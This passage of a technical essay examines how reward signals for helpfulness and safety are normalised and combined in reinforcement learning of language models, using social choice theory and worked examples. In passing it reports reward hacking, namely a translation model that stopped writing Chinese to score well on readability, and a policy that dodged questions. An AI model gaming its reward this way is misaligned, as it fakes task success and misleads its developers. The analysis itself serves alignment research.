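$$\tilde r_k = I \cdot r_k$$

In the mathematics task, an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but its share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the number of overlong answers, as one would expect.

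Conditioning works because it removes the conflict between the two rewards. A correct short answer earns (1, 1), a correct long one (1, 0) and any incorrect one (0, 0). Each outcome dominates the next, so changing the weights cannot reverse their order as long as both stay positive, and neither can adding a third response to the group. The weights then affect only how strongly training favours one outcome over another.

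This formula is straightforward to apply to pass-or-fail rewards but harder to apply to helpfulness and safety models. It needs a safety threshold, and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero from which to set one. It also assumes that 0 is the lowest possible reward, but helpfulness scores can be negative, as with the refusal that scored −1.0 in the cleaning-products example. If a developer replaced the helpfulness score of the gas instructions with 0, the instructions would still rank above the refusal on helpfulness. The developer would have to use a value below any score that a safe response could get.

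### Safety violations with high advantages

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that when a safety reward is added to other rewards without conditioning, a response that violates a safety rule can still get a higher advantage than one that doesn't. They trained models to act as caregivers in conversations with a simulated dementia patient, using three rewards for the whole conversation.

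The numbers are easy to construct. If two of eight conversations contain a violation, a pass-or-fail safety reward separates safe from unsafe conversations by 2.31 standard deviations. An unsafe conversation that leads a safe one by one standard deviation on each of the three caregiving rewards gains 3.00, so it finishes 0.69 ahead. The safety gap also changes with the share p of conversations that contain a violation:

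$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The gap is smallest, at 2.00, when half the group is unsafe. When the whole group is unsafe, safety contributes nothing, and training reinforces the unsafe responses that are best in other respects. GRPO also has this problem.

In the caregiving tests, 22.4% of conversations with the untrained model contained a violation. Training with GRPO reduced this to 11.5%, and training with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, reduced it to 7.6%. Adding a veto, which gives every conversation with a violation a fixed negative advantage, reduced GDPO's figure to 2.8%.

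### When a reward barely varies

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes problems when the scores barely differ. If every response has the same score on a reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Software usually sets the normalised scores to zero in this case, which is reasonable because the responses are tied on that reward.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences in reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with one of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Normalisation gives both groups nearly the same advantages, although the first has ten times the spread. In a diagnostic experiment, leaving out the division by the standard deviation led to faster improvement.

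With several rewards, noise in one can cancel a real difference in another. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe, and two responses score 3.0 and 1.0 on helpfulness but 2.99 and 3.01 on safety. The safety difference is probably meaningless. GDPO turns the higher score in each pair into +1 and the lower into −1, so the two recipes tie.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's training update for GRPO with a single total reward. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the variance doubles it. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a practical case from a product recommendation system, where the reward was the share of respondents who had named an item. If only one of 40 people had named the best item in a group, the normalised advantage could be as large as if all 40 had. One training run with this reward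 diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, which also controlled the length of the lists, was stable, so divergence is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

Lopsided groups are common even with pass-or-fail rewards. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) found that groups of eight with seven right responses and one wrong, or the reverse, made up 31% to 44% of the groups that contributed to training. In such a group, the odd one out gets a z-score of magnitude 2.65, and the other seven each get one of magnitude 0.38 with the opposite sign.

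The problem is especially relevant to safety rewards, which often stay constant until something goes wrong. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) says that GDPO's kind of normalisation didn't work for the reward used to train a document-reading model. Several of the reward's terms were penalties that are zero when nothing is wrong. Giving them the same spread as the other terms gave them as much influence as the qualities they were meant to protect. A developer might want a penalty for a serious safety violation to have that much influence, but probably not a penalty for a minor formatting fault, and the normalisation treats both alike.

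The OCRia-1 developers' revised version leaves these penalties out of the normalisation, sets a minimum for the standard deviation and clips extreme scores. They have tested it only on stored data. In the pancake example, a minimum of 0.1 would break the tie and put the more helpful recipe ahead by 1.8. But the minimum is in the same units as the scores, so it brings back some dependence on scale. If the safety model's scores had been 100 times as large, the minimum would have had no effect and the recipes would have tied again.

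### Other ways to set the divisor

All the alternatives to the group's standard deviation give reward k an effective weight of $w_k$ divided by some measure of spread. They differ in which responses they use to compute that measure.

| Divisor | What it depends on | Effect of one extra response | If a reward barely varies in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | Every response in the group | Can reverse two others | Magnifies small differences |
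| Group range (min-max) | The highest and lowest score | Can reverse two others only if it widens a range | Magnifies small differences |
| Batch standard deviation | All prompts in the batch | Usually very small | Small differences stay small, unless the whole batch is similar |
| Fixed reference | Responses collected in advance | None | Small differences stay small |

Min-max scaling sets the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1. A and B also tie under this method when they are the only two responses. Adding the very unsafe response puts A ahead by 0.82, and adding the very unhelpful one puts B ahead by 0.75. Adding copies, or any other response whose scores fall within the existing ranges, has no effect. For example, a response scoring 1.0 on both rewards would leave A and B tied, whereas with z-scores it would put B ahead by 0.33. However, a single faulty score at either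 extreme sets the scale for the whole group.

Statistics from the whole training batch are far less sensitive to one response. A batch of 512 prompts with 16 responses each contains 8,192 scores. If their standard deviation is 2, adding one response 10 points below the mean raises it by less than 0.2%. But the ranking of two responses then depends on the other prompts in the batch. If helpfulness has a batch standard deviation of 2, A beats B when the standard deviation for safety is above 1 and loses when it is below 1. The ranking could therefore differ between a batch of mostly harmless requests and one with many dangerous requests.

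Scores from Bradley-Terry models contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a standard deviation taken over raw scores from many prompts would include the variation in those constants. Subtracting each group's mean before measuring the spread removes them. OCRia-1's developers instead measure the spread within each group and average it over the groups in a training step. They then keep a running estimate of this average and use it to adjust the weights.

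Most tests of batch statistics have used a single reward, where the divisor can't change the order of responses within a group, so they show only how the divisor affects the strength and stability of training. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, recommends subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning model, compared group normalisation, normalisation over small batches and no normalisation, and found no significant difference in performance.

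Fixed-reference normalisation measures the spread of scores on responses collected in advance. If the reference standard deviations are 2.0 for helpfulness and 1.25 for safety, A beats B by 0.2 whatever else is in the group. This also removes the reward model's arbitrary scale, provided the developer remeasures the spread whenever the reward model changes. The same idea works for simple quantities such as length. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) divide the length of a model's notes about an image by the average length in their training data in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*.

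Ichihara and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with GRPO to translate English into Chinese exploited a readability reward by not writing Chinese at all. This happened in 68.7% of outputs, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% when each reward was normalised separately within the group. GRPO also pursued readability at the expense of accuracy when translating English into Japanese. For that language pair, the researchers tested fixed statistics by estimating each reward's mean and variance on translation data from 2021 and keeping them constant. Neither fixed nor group statistics led to reward hacking, and group statistics did slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. They also warn that fixed statistics need a separate pass over the data, and that training became unstable when the statistics differed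 between kinds of text.

Fixed statistics also become outdated as training changes the policy. Suppose the helpfulness and safety scores are uncorrelated and start with equal spread after normalisation. If the policy then learns to avoid most unsafe answers, the spread of the safety scores might fall to a fifth of its original value. Safety's share of the variance in the combined score would drop from 50% to about 4%. The statistics can also become wrong because a reward model's scores may behave differently on the new kinds of text that the policy learns to write.

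Developers can update the statistics gradually instead. *DCPO* (2025) pools a prompt's scores across all rounds of training so far, so by the tenth round the newest group makes up a tenth of the data. This reduces the effect of one odd sample, but the average lags behind the policy. *K-Score* (2026) makes a similar criticism of running averages, whose behaviour depends on how quickly they discount old data.

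Whether to update the statistics when safety's share of the variance falls depends on what the weights mean. If a developer wants safety always to supply half of the training signal, the old statistics are wrong and need replacing. But if the weights set how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth, there is no reason to change that rate just because most responses have become safe. Updating the divisor would make the remaining safety differences count five times as much, even though none had become more serious.

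## Why no rule can ignore scale and avoid every reversal

A weighted sum of raw scores depends on each reward model's scale, and GDPO's sum of normalised scores depends on which other responses are in the group. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, shows that a rule can avoid both weaknesses only if the same criterion settles every disagreement about which of two responses is better. The exception is a rule that has information beyond those two responses' scores.

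### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the original theorem in 1951, and it concerned voters. But nothing in the mathematics requires the voters to be people. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that the same framework can serve as a theory of decisions with several objectives. Here each reward model takes the place of a voter and each response the place of an outcome. The four conditions in the textbook chapter *Arrow’s impossibility result* then become:

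- The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of rankings by the criteria.
- If every criterion ranks one response above another, so does the rule.
- The order of two responses depends only on how each criterion orders those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No criterion is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the rule always follows.

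Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three responses and a finite number of criteria. Majority voting among the criteria, for example, fails the first condition because it can produce cycles.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the responses, whereas reward models produce numbers. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the theorem to rules that use numerical scores. He showed that the impossibility remains if the ranking must stay the same when one criterion's scores are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them, independently of the other criteria.

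Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that two responses have only two scores on each criterion, and changing the scale and shift can turn these into any other two scores in the same order. For example, multiplying by 46.5 and subtracting 39.5 turns helpfulness scores of 3 and 1 into 100 and 7. If scale and shift are arbitrary, we can learn only which response is more helpful from the two scores. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that comparing the sizes of two gaps on one criterion requires at least three responses, and under independence the rule cannot use the third.

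### A proof for two criteria

With only helpfulness and safety, the proof is short. It assumes that:

1. Scores can take any values, in any combination.
2. The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking.
3. A response that scores higher on both criteria ranks higher.
4. The order of two responses depends only on their own scores.
5. The rule treats responses equally, so only their scores matter. A rule that always put refusals last would violate this.
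6. Changing the scale or shift of either criterion separately leaves the ranking unchanged.

Let a conflict be a pair in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Take any two conflicts. In the first, the more helpful response scores $(h_1, s_1)$ and the safer one $(h_2, s_2)$. In the second, they score $(h_1', s_1')$ and $(h_2', s_2')$. Now multiply the first pair's helpfulness and safety scores by

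$$a_h = \frac{h_1' - h_2'}{h_1 - h_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_s = \frac{s_1' - s_2'}{s_1 - s_2}$$

Both factors are positive, because the numerator and denominator of each fraction have the same sign. Adding a suitable constant to each criterion's scores then turns the first pair into the second. By assumption 6, the rule must settle both conflicts the same way.

In the running example, A scores (3.0, 0.5) and B scores (1.0, 1.5). If we multiply helpfulness by 0.005 and add 0.995, and multiply safety by 50 and subtract 25, A scores (1.01, 0) and B scores (1.00, 50). A rule that ignores scale and prefers A in the original pair must also prefer A here, even though A is only 0.01 points higher on helpfulness and 50 points lower on safety.

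That leaves three possibilities: the more helpful response wins every conflict, the safer response wins every conflict, or all conflicts tie.

Tying every pair that the two criteria rank in opposite orders leads to a contradiction. Let X score (0, 3), Y score (1, 1) and Z score (2, 2). The criteria disagree on how X compares with Y and with Z, so X ties with both, and transitivity makes Y and Z tie. But Z scores higher than Y on both criteria, so it must rank higher.

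One criterion therefore determines the ranking whenever the two disagree. Suppose it is safety. The only case left is a response X that is safer than Y and equally helpful. Choose a response Z that is less helpful than both, with a safety score between theirs. X ranks above Z because it is better on both criteria, and Z ranks above Y because it is safer, so X ranks above Y. So the safer response always ranks higher, and helpfulness can matter only when the safety scores are exactly equal, as in a lexicographic rule.

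The theorem doesn't specify which criterion should determine the ranking. If a developer also wants the rule to treat the criteria alike, no rule meets all the conditions. The result extends to any finite number of criteria, and partial agreement on scale helps only partly. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* covers voters in groups whose scales are independent of one another, and finds that one group alone determines the ranking. If helpfulness and correctness shared a scale but safety did not, the ranking would depend either on the first two together or on safety alone.

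### Three ways out

To keep one criterion from deciding every conflict, a developer can supply information that makes the scales comparable or let the order of two responses depend on the other candidates. The alternative is to accept the theorem's conclusion and give one criterion priority.

| Family of rules | Way out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights or fixed-reference normalisation | Comparable scales | Someone must justify the exchange rate |
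| Ranking by the worst score | Comparable scales and zero points | A shift in one model's scores can change the winner |
| Safety threshold, then helpfulness | A fixed point on the safety scale | The threshold needs a meaning |
| Sum after candidate-set normalisation, as in GDPO, the AHP and TOPSIS | Dependence on the candidate set | A third response can reverse two others |
| Voting rules that use only ranks | Dependence on the candidate set | A third response can reverse two others |
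| Outranking rules | Dependence on the candidate set, once pairwise results become a ranking | Thresholds also need resetting when scales change |
| Lexicographic rule | Priority for one criterion | The smallest safety gap outweighs any helpfulness |

The available rules depend on the kind of information a developer supplies. Roberts reports that if the units are comparable but the zero points are not, the only rules that meet the other conditions are weighted sums, apart from how they break ties. Weighted sums suit Bradley-Terry models, whose training leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt.

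If a developer can instead compare levels, such as by judging a safety score of 2 to be worse than a helpfulness score of 3, the rule can rank responses by their worst score. On the earlier question about cleaning products, the careful answer wins under this rule because its worst score is 2.0 and that of the gas instructions is −1.0. But suppose training had made every safety score five points higher, a change that has no meaning for Bradley-Terry scores. The careful answer's worst score would then be 3.0 and that of the gas instructions 4.0, so this seemingly cautious rule would choose the dangerous response.

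Even when units and levels are both comparable, a rule is limited in the trade-offs it can make. In an example from Roberts, a rule that ranks (10, 10) equal to (8, 14) must also rank it equal to (6, 18), because rescaling both criteria in the same way turns one comparison into the other. If the first number is safety and the second is helpfulness, a rule that lets 4 points of helpfulness make up for losing 2 points of safety must also let 8 make up for losing 4. A developer who wants each further loss of safety to require a larger gain in helpfulness also needs an absolute reference point.

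Voting theorists usually respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains. This leaves many rules, which disagree with each other; in an example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting methods choose three different winners. Giving up independence is also easier to accept in an election, where the candidates are fixed before anyone votes. A reward model's candidates are sampled randomly from a policy, so two runs on the same prompt could rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

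One such rule is min-max scaling of each voter's scores. Arrow objected to it, according to d'Aspremont and Gevers, because adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option ranks first. With responses A and B, for example, adding a response that scores (0, −4) puts A ahead by 0.48, while adding one that scores (−5, 0) puts B ahead by 0.42, although both added responses are worse than A and B on both criteria. D'Aspremont and Gevers think the objection is weaker if the worst imaginable outcome is always among the options. If a best response were also always included, the range would never change, and the method would become fixed-reference normalisation.

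Alamdari and colleagues use a related idea to combine different people's reward functions. They rank a policy by the share of all possible policies that it beats, measured by volume. This share doesn't depend on which alternatives are sampled or how each reward function is scaled. It does depend on what counts as a possible policy, and some of the resulting rules are computationally hard to apply. A developer could approximate the method by giving each response its percentile in a large, fixed collection of responses. This uses the collection to make the scores comparable and assumes that equal steps in percentile matter equally.

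### Where the assumptions fail

The proof relies on scores that can take any value, so the theorem does not hold for pass-or-fail checks, which make up many of the rewards in language-model training. Counting the checks that each response passes gives a complete and transitive ranking, treats the checks alike and compares two responses using only their own results. This is the same as majority voting among the checks, because a check counts as a vote for one response only if that response passes and the other fails. The contradiction in the proof needs three levels of score, and pass-or-fail checks have two. Learned reward models usually produce continuous scores, so this exception applies to them only if a developer sets a threshold to convert their scores into passes and fails.

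Assumption 6 is also too strong for a Bradley-Terry model, whose scale reflects how consistently annotators agree. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) similarly argue in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* that, because human perception has limited accuracy, the smallest differences a person can notice are enough to fix an almost unique scale for that person's preferences. On this view, adding raw Bradley-Terry scores is a reasonable rule, with annotator agreement as the common unit. But annotator agreement doesn't measure importance, so using it to trade helpfulness against safety is a value judgement.

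A rough estimate of the exchange rate can be enough for some decisions. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that earlier work had considered only full comparability or none, and developed the cases in between. In the running example, A beats B unless the correct factor on the safety scores is above 2. A developer who is confident that the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore choose A. If the plausible range is 1 to 3, the pair remains undecided. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it shows which decisions depend on the unsettled exchange rate.

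Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object to the framework itself, because a rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish a real change from a change of unit. In their example, two people have well-being of 40 and 70 under option x, and 50 each under option y. The rule ranks the option with the larger total first, unless someone falls below a fixed level of well-being, in which case it gives priority to the worse-off person. Here it ranks x first. If everyone's well-being then halves, the numbers become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the rule ranks y first. Halving the unit of measurement restores the original numbers, so independence requires the rule to rank x first again, although nobody is better off. A rule that also takes the unit into account can keep y first.

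For reward models, this means tying weights and thresholds to a particular model version and resetting them after retraining. The adapted swing-weight formula resets the weights automatically, and a third response can't change how it ranks the other two. This doesn't contradict Sen's theorem, because the formula's reference responses provide information that the theorem rules out using.

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, kept the zero point fixed but let each criterion have its own unit. If no score is negative, a continuous rule can rank options by a weighted product of scores. If scores can be positive or negative, one criterion must again determine the ranking. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof, which begins much like the one above. Rescaling can turn the scores of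 any helpful but unsafe response, positive on the first criterion and negative on the second, into those of any other such response. The rule must therefore rank all such responses above a response that scores zero on both criteria, or all of them below it.

That theorem also requires continuity, which prevents a tiny change in scores from causing a jump in the ranking. A hard safety threshold violates this condition by design. Suppose a rule ranks every response with a safety score of at least zero above every response with a negative one, and orders the responses within each group by helpfulness. Changing the unit of either score leaves the ranking unchanged, other responses can't affect how any two are ordered, and neither criterion decides every conflict. The rule needs no exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, but it needs a zero on the safety scale that separates acceptable responses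 from unacceptable ones.

### Disagreement inside one reward model

Researchers have also applied social choice theory to an earlier stage of training, where annotators disagree about the responses used to train a single reward model. The annotators are the voters, and fitting the model combines their preferences. Solving this problem for a safety model would not determine how many points of helpfulness one point of safety is worth.

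Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that such a model, when fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss or many similar losses, can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. Its ranking can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

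Ge and colleagues' proof uses three responses that differ substantially and a near-copy of each. The annotators disagree about the three originals, but all of them prefer one near-copy to its original. The differences among the originals largely determine the feature weights, which happen to favour that original over its near-copy. Correcting this small error would increase the loss elsewhere, so training leaves it in place. The result applies most directly to a linear layer on top of a frozen network. Training the whole network also changes the features, and Ge and colleagues note that unanimous preferences are preserved when the model can give each response any score.

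Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) later clarified when these failures occur. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, they show that reward modelling can follow majority preferences when each pair has at most one label, which is common in practice. For pairs with several labels, they recommend training on the majority's choice.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an error in Ge and colleagues' proof that can be corrected without changing its conclusion. They also describe Hollender and Kraiczy's (2026) finding that replacing the linear function with a polynomial of limited degree doesn't remove either failure. Nasipuri and colleagues' own method lets each training response's score depart slightly from the linear score, and penalises both these departures and the comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences,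 the resulting linear model violated unanimous or majority preferences 16.12% less often than one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

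## Giving scores a common meaning before combining them

Sen's theorem applies to scores whose scale and shift have no meaning. One way to avoid the theorem is to convert each score into a quantity that means the same thing on every criterion, such as the probability that a response is good enough. Most such conversions fix the zero point of the scores but still depend on their scale. Multiplying scores has the opposite weakness, because the resulting ranking doesn't depend on scale but requires each score to have a true zero.

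### Adding log-probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what a developer wants the trained policy to do. Let G equal 1 if a response is good and 0 if it isn't. The ideal policy would sample from the reference model's responses but favour the good ones:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

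As shown earlier, training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(u(x,y)/\beta)$. If $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, this equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times that probability raised to the power $1/\beta$. The exponent sets how strongly the policy favours responses that are likely to be good.

The next step is to get that probability from a Bradley-Terry model. The researchers call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response $y^{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference directly, so the transformed reward is

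$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels in the subtraction. With several criteria, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements on different criteria are independent, the probability of passing them all is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_k^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

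Under this log-sigmoid-centred transformation, each extra point of reward adds less as the score rises. It adds about 0.95 when a response is three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 when it is three points above. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats its references 90% of the time on both criteria with another that beats them 45% of the time on one criterion and 99% on the other. The two have the same total raw reward, but with the transformed reward and β at 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

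The independence assumption concerns only the judgements of one given response, so it still allows helpful responses to be less safe on average. But it fails if an annotator who misreads a response tends to misjudge both qualities, and this can change which response wins. In the running example, with both references at a score of zero, A is good with probability 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.62 on safety, and B with probability 0.73 and 0.82. Under independence, B is slightly more likely to pass both, by 0.598 to 0.593. If the two judgements coincide as often as possible, B leads by 0.73 to 0.62. If they coincide as rarely as possible, A leads by 0.58 to 0.55. Separate reward models contain no information about which case applies.

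The 2024 experiments used models that are small by today's standards. The researchers trained two 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A response won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, both in best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning at every distance from the starting model. Policies trained on the transformed sum also had more balanced scores, whereas those trained on raw sums often scored high on one criterion and low on the other.

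In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because the constant cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward. Without a reference, a score of zero corresponds to a different level of quality on each prompt, so the log-sigmoid flattens too early on some prompts and too late on others.

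In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found much less benefit when they combined three existing reward models and measured how often the result agreed with human preferences on two datasets.

| Method | LM-Arena | PPE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 60.43% | 60.24% |
| Average of normalised scores | 56.49% | 58.93% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred sum | 56.58% | 59.54% |

This is a weak test of the original idea. All three models estimate overall preference, so a response does not need to pass each one separately. Zhang and colleagues also divided each model's scores by their standard deviation before applying the logistic function, so its output was no longer the probability of a preference. They used one median per model as the reference for every prompt, so the prompt-specific constants did not cancel. Still, the result suggests that the formula adds little when the conditions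 that justify it do not hold.

### Why the scale still matters

Subtracting a reference removes the shift but leaves the scale unchanged. The table shows the running example with both references at zero and the safety scores multiplied by different factors.

| Factor on safety scores | A, plain sum | B, plain sum | A, log-sigmoid | B, log-sigmoid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | **3.25** | 1.75 | **−0.625** | −0.700 |
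| 1 | **3.50** | 2.50 | −0.523 | **−0.515** |
| 3 | 4.50 | **5.50** | **−0.250** | −0.324 |

With the original scores, the transformed sum narrowly favours B, but halving the safety scores puts A ahead. Tripling them also puts A ahead, because both responses are then so far above the safety reference that B's extra safety adds little to the sum. B wins only when the safety scores are multiplied by a factor between about 0.92 and 2. A weighted sum of the original scores can change its ranking of two responses only once as the scale of one score grows, so here the transformation makes the effect of a scale error harder to predict.

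This dependence is partly intentional. The transformation treats the Bradley-Terry scale as log-odds of a preference, which makes probability the common unit. That is reasonable if the model is calibrated, meaning that annotators agree with it about 90% of the time when it predicts 90%. But label noise and training choices can distort the scale. A developer could check calibration on held-out comparisons and multiply each model's scores by the factor that makes its predictions fit best. Even then, equal probabilities on safety and helpfulness need not be equally important.

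A developer can express such priorities through the choice of references. Wang and colleagues lower the reference for a criterion that should matter less, rather than weighting the transformed rewards. Responses then pass that reference sooner, and training concentrates on the other criteria. When optimising harmlessness alone, they used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the 85th percentile of the scores. When combining the two, they used medians for best-of-n selection and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

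### Penalising shortfalls below a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take a similar curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, and for whom the first units are worth an enormous amount. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor λ for scores below it and a curvature γ for scores above it:

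$$T(r) = \begin{cases} U_\gamma(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \lambda\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases} \qquad U_\gamma(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma}, \quad U_1(c) = \ln c$$

The researchers used the same Anthropic data as the 2024 experiments, with Gemma 2B as both the policy and the starting point for the two reward models. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. They chose λ = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 by searching on validation data. A larger model then compared responses from this policy with those from a policy trained on the plain sum. It judged the new policy's responses more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%, excluding ties.

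The harmlessness result falls to 61% when each tie counts as half a win, which implies that more than half the comparisons were ties. The new policy was therefore more harmless on about a third of the prompts and less harmless on about a ninth.

Most of the benefit came from the penalty. Setting λ to 1 slightly reduced harmlessness and sharply reduced helpfulness, because the policy began to dodge questions. Removing the curvature made little difference.

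Below the threshold, the transformation is a straight line. With λ = 2, two points of helpfulness offset each point by which safety falls short of the threshold, however dangerous the response, so the rule remains compensatory. The next table applies both transformations to the four answers about cleaning products.

| Response | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid, references at 0 | Log-sigmoid, refusal as safety reference | Inada, threshold 0 | Inada, threshold 2 |
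|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful answer | 5.00 | −0.18 | −1.36 | 4.10 | 3.00 |
| Gas instructions | 3.50 | −1.32 | −4.03 | 2.50 | −1.50 |
| Refusal | 2.00 | −1.36 | −2.01 | 0.39 | −0.31 |
| Vague warning | 3.00 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 2.42 | 0.50 |

All five versions put the careful answer first. But if the policy produced only the gas instructions and the refusal, the plain sum and both versions with a reference or threshold of 0 would choose the instructions. With a threshold of 0, the Inada-inspired version widens the instructions' lead from 1.5 points to 2.1, because it lowers the refusal's high safety score by more than it penalises the instructions. The instructions come last only when the reference or threshold is high enough, so its position matters at least as much as the shape of the curve.

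The Inada-inspired method applies one threshold to all prompts, which is a problem because Bradley-Terry training does not determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, as in the log-sigmoid method, would fix this, but the effect of the factor λ would still depend on the reward model's units.

### Products and geometric means

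Like the multiplicative version of the AHP, a product of reward scores ranks responses the same way whatever the scale. In the running example, A and B tie at 1.5, and they would still tie if every safety score tripled.

The product, however, depends on where each score's zero point is set. Adding 1 to both safety scores makes A win by 4.5 to 2.5, while adding 1 to both helpfulness scores makes B win by 3.0 to 2.0. Neither change affects the preferences a Bradley-Terry model predicts. Negative scores make this worse, because a response scoring −2 on helpfulness and −3 on safety would get a product of 6, the same as the careful answer about cleaning products.

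A product of scores is meaningful when each score has a real zero, as a probability does. The log-sigmoid-centred sum is the logarithm of such a product, so best-of-n selection would give the same result with either. They differ in reinforcement learning because the logarithm keeps falling as responses get worse, while the product is nearly the same for all very bad responses. For example, when the probability of being good on safety falls from 1% to 0.1%, the logarithm drops by 2.3 but the product drops by less than 0.01.

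A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. With equal weights, it ranks candidates in the same order as a plain product. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules with language models, uses a geometric mean of several property scores because it behaves like a smooth version of the minimum. The approximation is loose, since for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the minimum is 0.1.

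*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes ByteDance's system for arranging items on a shopping page, sets the zero point for each objective from the candidates themselves. It rescales each objective so that the worst candidate in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1, raises anything below 0.0001 to that value, and takes a weighted geometric mean. This makes rank reversal more severe than under GDPO. With equal weights, A and B tie when they are the only candidates. Adding the very unsafe response from the earlier example, which scores 1 on helpfulness and −4 on safety, puts A ahead by 0.90 to 0.01. Adding the very unhelpful one instead, which scores −5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, puts B ahead by 0.87 to 0.01. The response that is worst on a criterion gets a combined score near 0, even if its original score on that criterion is acceptable.

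The developers compared the method with GRPO and GDPO, using their own reward model to estimate the improvement over the existing system.

| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |

The results varied by several percentage points from day to day, so they don't establish a ranking. They also come from shopping, where a poor score on one objective costs money but isn't a safety failure.

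### OpenAI's safe-completions

The best-known product of rewards comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training of GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then to comply fully or refuse. That fails on dual-use requests, where the same question could come from a student or an attacker. The newer method judges the response instead of the request, and multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

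$$r = h \cdot s$$

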